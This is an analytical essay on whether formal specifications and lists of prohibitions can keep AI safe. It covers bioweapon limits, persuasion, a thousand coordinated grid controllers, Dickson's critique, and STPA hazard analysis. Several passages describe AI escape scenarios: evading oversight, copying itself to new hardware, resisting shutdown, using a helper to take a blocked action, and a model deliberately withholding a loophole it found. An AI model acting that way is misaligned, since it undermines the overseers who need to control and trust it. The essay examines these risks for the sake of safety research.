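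This limit would block what is probably the easiest way to make a modified pathogen. It wouldn't affect chemical weapons, or synthesisers already in use that have no such check. Restricting the agent alone would achieve even less, because other tools are available. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### Persuasion through ordinary conversation

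A boundary property has trouble with persuasion because persuasion reaches people through their eyes and ears. The other properties do no better, because good and bad persuasion can look alike from outside. In one experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, three exchanges with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months. In another, talking to an AI changed people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 points, compared with 9 when they talked to a person. A cap on how far an AI may change beliefs would forbid correcting a conspiracy theory as well as spreading one. A ban on false statements would be more selective, but a system can mislead people using only true statements.

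A limit on each conversation also doesn't cap the total effect. Suppose a chatbot talks to 20 million voters, and each conversation makes the voter one percentage point more likely to support a certain candidate. The candidate gains 200,000 votes, though no transcript looks suspicious. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift.

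A narrower property might be feasible, requiring that the chatbot's answers not depend on which candidate its owner supports. This is a form of noninterference, with the owner's preference as the secret, so a verifier could compare two copies of the system that differ only in that input. This check would detect a hidden instruction added by the owner, but not a preference the owner trained into the model, because there would then be no separate input to vary. The property also doesn't cover persuasion that nobody intended, which may arise when training on users' feedback rewards a model for manipulating them.

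### A thousand compliant controllers

Copies of a controller can fail together because they share a flaw, but a group of systems can also cause a collapse when none of them fails. Suppose 1,000 controllers on the British grid each manage 5 megawatts of batteries. Each has a valid proof that its orders will keep the frequency in its band, relative to a model that treats everything else on the grid as ordinary supply and demand. At six o'clock the price of electricity drops, and all of them start charging within the same second. With 102 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, one controller alone would lower the frequency by about 0.001 hertz per second. Together they lower it by

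$$\frac{50 \times 5}{2 \times 102} \approx 1.2\ \text{hertz per second},$$

so it reaches 48.8 hertz, where relays start to disconnect customers, after about a second. Every proof was correct, but every model left out the other 999 controllers.

German engineers discovered a similar danger before it did any damage. Grid rules had required many solar installations to switch off if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which was harmless while there were few of them. By 2011 there were so many that if they all switched off together, the European grid could have lost far more than 3 gigawatts, the largest sudden loss it was designed to withstand. Germany had to change the settings on hundreds of thousands of installations.

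A joint specification can prevent such accidents by dividing up a shared allowance. If reserves respond within two seconds and the frequency may fall by at most 0.5 hertz before then, the controllers can together change their power by at most

$$\frac{0.25 \times 2 \times 102}{50} \approx 1\ \text{gigawatt}$$

in any two seconds. Each of the 1,000 controllers could then guarantee to change by no more than 1 megawatt in that time, and its proof could assume the same of the others. The guarantee would fail if another company installed 1,000 more controllers with the same allowance, even though none of the original ones had changed. Somebody therefore has to keep a register and reduce every allowance as the number grows.

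AI agents may be harder to coordinate than batteries because nobody has an equation for their combined effect. Bengio and colleagues note that agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, though they found little evidence of this from deployed systems.

### Steps that many scenarios share

The case for a short list of prohibitions is strongest for scenarios in which an AI escapes human control. Bengio and colleagues say such an AI would have to combine several capabilities, which might include evading oversight, persuading people and copying itself to new hardware. An AI that plans to crash the financial system and one that plans to build a weapon probably both need computing power that people can't switch off.

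Let $S_j$ be the set of steps that scenario $j$ needs, and let $B$ be the set of steps that the specification blocks. The specification stops the scenario if

$$B \cap S_j \neq \varnothing.$$

A few well-chosen prohibitions can prevent many catastrophic scenarios, including some that nobody has described. This is a good reason to limit an AI's resources, boundary crossing and resistance to shutdown, even without a complete list of what it might do.

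The argument fails where people give an AI what it would otherwise have to take, as when a power grid's owner lets an AI run it. Bengio and colleagues identify access and permissions as two of the main factors in how dangerous a deployment is, and they warn that developers may face pressure to spend less on limiting them. Gradual disempowerment consists almost entirely of people handing over control voluntarily, so blocking theft and sabotage does little to prevent it. An agent can also get around a block by having a helper take the blocked action, unless the helper is subject to the same limits.

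### Whether a finite list can be enough

One commenter on Dalrymple's plan objected that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure existential safety. In the commenter's example, AI systems automate the whole economy while respecting everyone's boundaries. They wait until people can no longer run the economy themselves and then stop maintaining the machines that keep people alive. A defender of boundaries replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft.

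That reply works only if there was an agreement. A reversibility requirement handles the example better. If people must always be able to take over food and power supplies within a month, automation would violate the specification once too few people could still do the work, which might be years before the machines stopped. The requirement would have to apply to all the AI systems together, since no single system would have made people dependent.

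The deontic sufficiency hypothesis requires a list of prohibitions that is both strict enough and feasible. Examples like this one are unlikely to settle whether such a list exists, because each counterexample suggests another prohibition, which may have its own counterexample.

Young raises a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour through rules has fundamental limits. Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. The result concerns how hard checking can be, and doesn't show that a list must leave something out. Engineers also routinely solve NP-complete problems when they verify chip designs, because the cases they meet are often much easier than the worst ones.

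The hypothesis is most defensible in the modest form Dalrymple gave it. The prohibitions have to prevent only existential catastrophes, so a blackout or a manipulated election wouldn't refute the hypothesis. They may also have to last only a few weeks, whereas gradual disempowerment would probably take years.

Pathogens are a harder case because a prohibition applies only to the systems it is built into, so it won't stop a terrorist who uses a different model. Dalrymple would address this by having the constrained AI help end the period of danger from other AI systems. But the AI would need a great deal of influence to do that, which a strict cap on power might forbid. Nobody has yet produced a list and shown that it meets both of the hypothesis's conditions.

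### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification is very unlikely to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One reason is that proofs are about symbols, which may not match the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the logic of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

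Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complicated to model. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, while predicting what a new virus does to a person could mean simulating trillions of cells over years. Modellers would also need data on the body's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect physics can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from data and allow for the uncertainty. Dickson thinks this problem deserves much more than a footnote, since a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took 1.4 petabytes of data. Finally, anyone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

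Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. For example, they could prove that a synthesiser requires a signature without simulating the human body. Another defender said that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make, since the 2024 paper describes machines that cannot make *certain* pathogens. That objection is partly fair, but the same paper also gives an example in which the risk of harmful applications must stay below a bound, which would require predicting harm.

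Others pointed out that a guarantee can be probabilistic. Dickson answered that a 1% chance of producing a pathogen is still far too high, and that proving even a weak bound would probably take almost as much modelling as proving a strong one. That may be true of viruses, but in other domains a crude model with pessimistic assumptions can often give a loose bound with much less work.

Omohundro also gave the example of bridges, which engineers build safely by following precise rules that software could check. A critic replied that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stay up, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that obeyed the rules and still fell down. I think this is one of the best objections in the exchange, because a capable AI searching for loopholes is much more like a saboteur than an ordinary engineer.

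Another commenter said it is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but far harder to prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To forbid that, the specification would have to cover harmful effects on machines that nobody has modelled.

Omohundro mainly wants to secure infrastructure against AI attacks, which avoids some of this difficulty because the specification describes the target instead of the attacker. "This server never reveals its keys" is much easier to write than a list of everything an AI must not do to servers. However, an AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, and nobody can write such a specification for a human mind.

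Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and data. Since then, AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, but it hasn't produced a model of the human body that could support a proof about a new virus. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also criticises papers that claim too much, but likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches. At least one defender of guaranteed-safe AI similarly treats it as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

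### How safety engineers look for missing hazards

Engineers in other industries have long needed to find dangers that nobody has listed. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s, a team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to what each part is supposed to do. If the controller orders a battery to discharge at 50 megawatts, the team asks what would happen if the order never arrived, if the battery delivered 80 megawatts, or if it charged instead. The team then looks for causes and checks whether existing safeguards are enough.

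Analysts use HAZOP to look for departures from the design, so they could easily miss the thousand controllers, which all worked as designed. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed a four-step method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), partly to find accidents in which no component fails.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
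2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and organisations, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to provide it, to get its timing or order wrong, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about.

For the batteries, analysts could find in step 3 that an order to charge is dangerous when many other controllers give the same order, and in step 4 that no controller has any information about the others. But they will find this only if their diagram includes the other controllers.

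Studies comparing hazard-analysis methods have had mixed results. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students try STPA and two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from the ways each component can fail. STPA produced more safety requirements but took the students longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues found in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019) that STPA and failure mode analysis gave similar results for a car's collision-avoidance system. Leveson and John Thomas report much better results for STPA in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), but they are the method's leading advocates.

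None of these studies could count the hazards that every method missed, because nobody has a complete list for a real system. Two independent analyses do allow a rough estimate. If one finds $n_1$ hazards, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the total is about

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The same formula works for errors in specifications. The two AI auditors found 33 and 30 defects in *Vero*, with 25 in common, which suggests a total of about 40. Together they found 38. But this estimate covers only the kinds of defect that the auditors could recognise. Teams with similar training also tend to miss the same hazards, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

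STPA can be exhaustive within its own diagram. With 12 control actions, four ways for each to be unsafe, and ten yes-or-no conditions that might matter, there are

$$12 \times 4 \times 2^{10} = 49{,}152$$

combinations, and software can list them all. If an eleventh condition matters and the analysts have left it out, going through every combination won't reveal it.

### Hazard analysis for AI

Bengio and colleagues include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) among the methods researchers have applied to AI, but found limited evidence of how well AI risk-management practices work in the real world. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that might work against the company using it. The analysis identified causes of accidents that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends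 using STPA to supplement existing methods and check their coverage. The paper demonstrates STPA on only one scenario, so it can't show how much STPA would miss.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Aarya Doshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the hazard analysis method STPA to find hazards in an agent's work, then turning the results into formal, enforceable rules about where data may go and in what order the agent may use its tools. For the software agent, a hazard such as "a customer's record reaches a stranger" would become a rule about which recipients may receive data with a certain label. This gives each rule a documented reason, so reviewers can trace a missing rule to a hazard that nobody identified.

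AI can also do part of the analysis. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Yi Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency braking system and to software that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT was unreliable by itself but sometimes outperformed human experts when people guided it carefully. Today's models are far more capable, so a specification writer could ask one to describe catastrophes that could occur even if every system obeyed the specification. A single convincing answer would show that the specification is incomplete. If the model found none, the specification could still be incomplete. The model might share the writer's blind spots or deliberately withhold a loophole.
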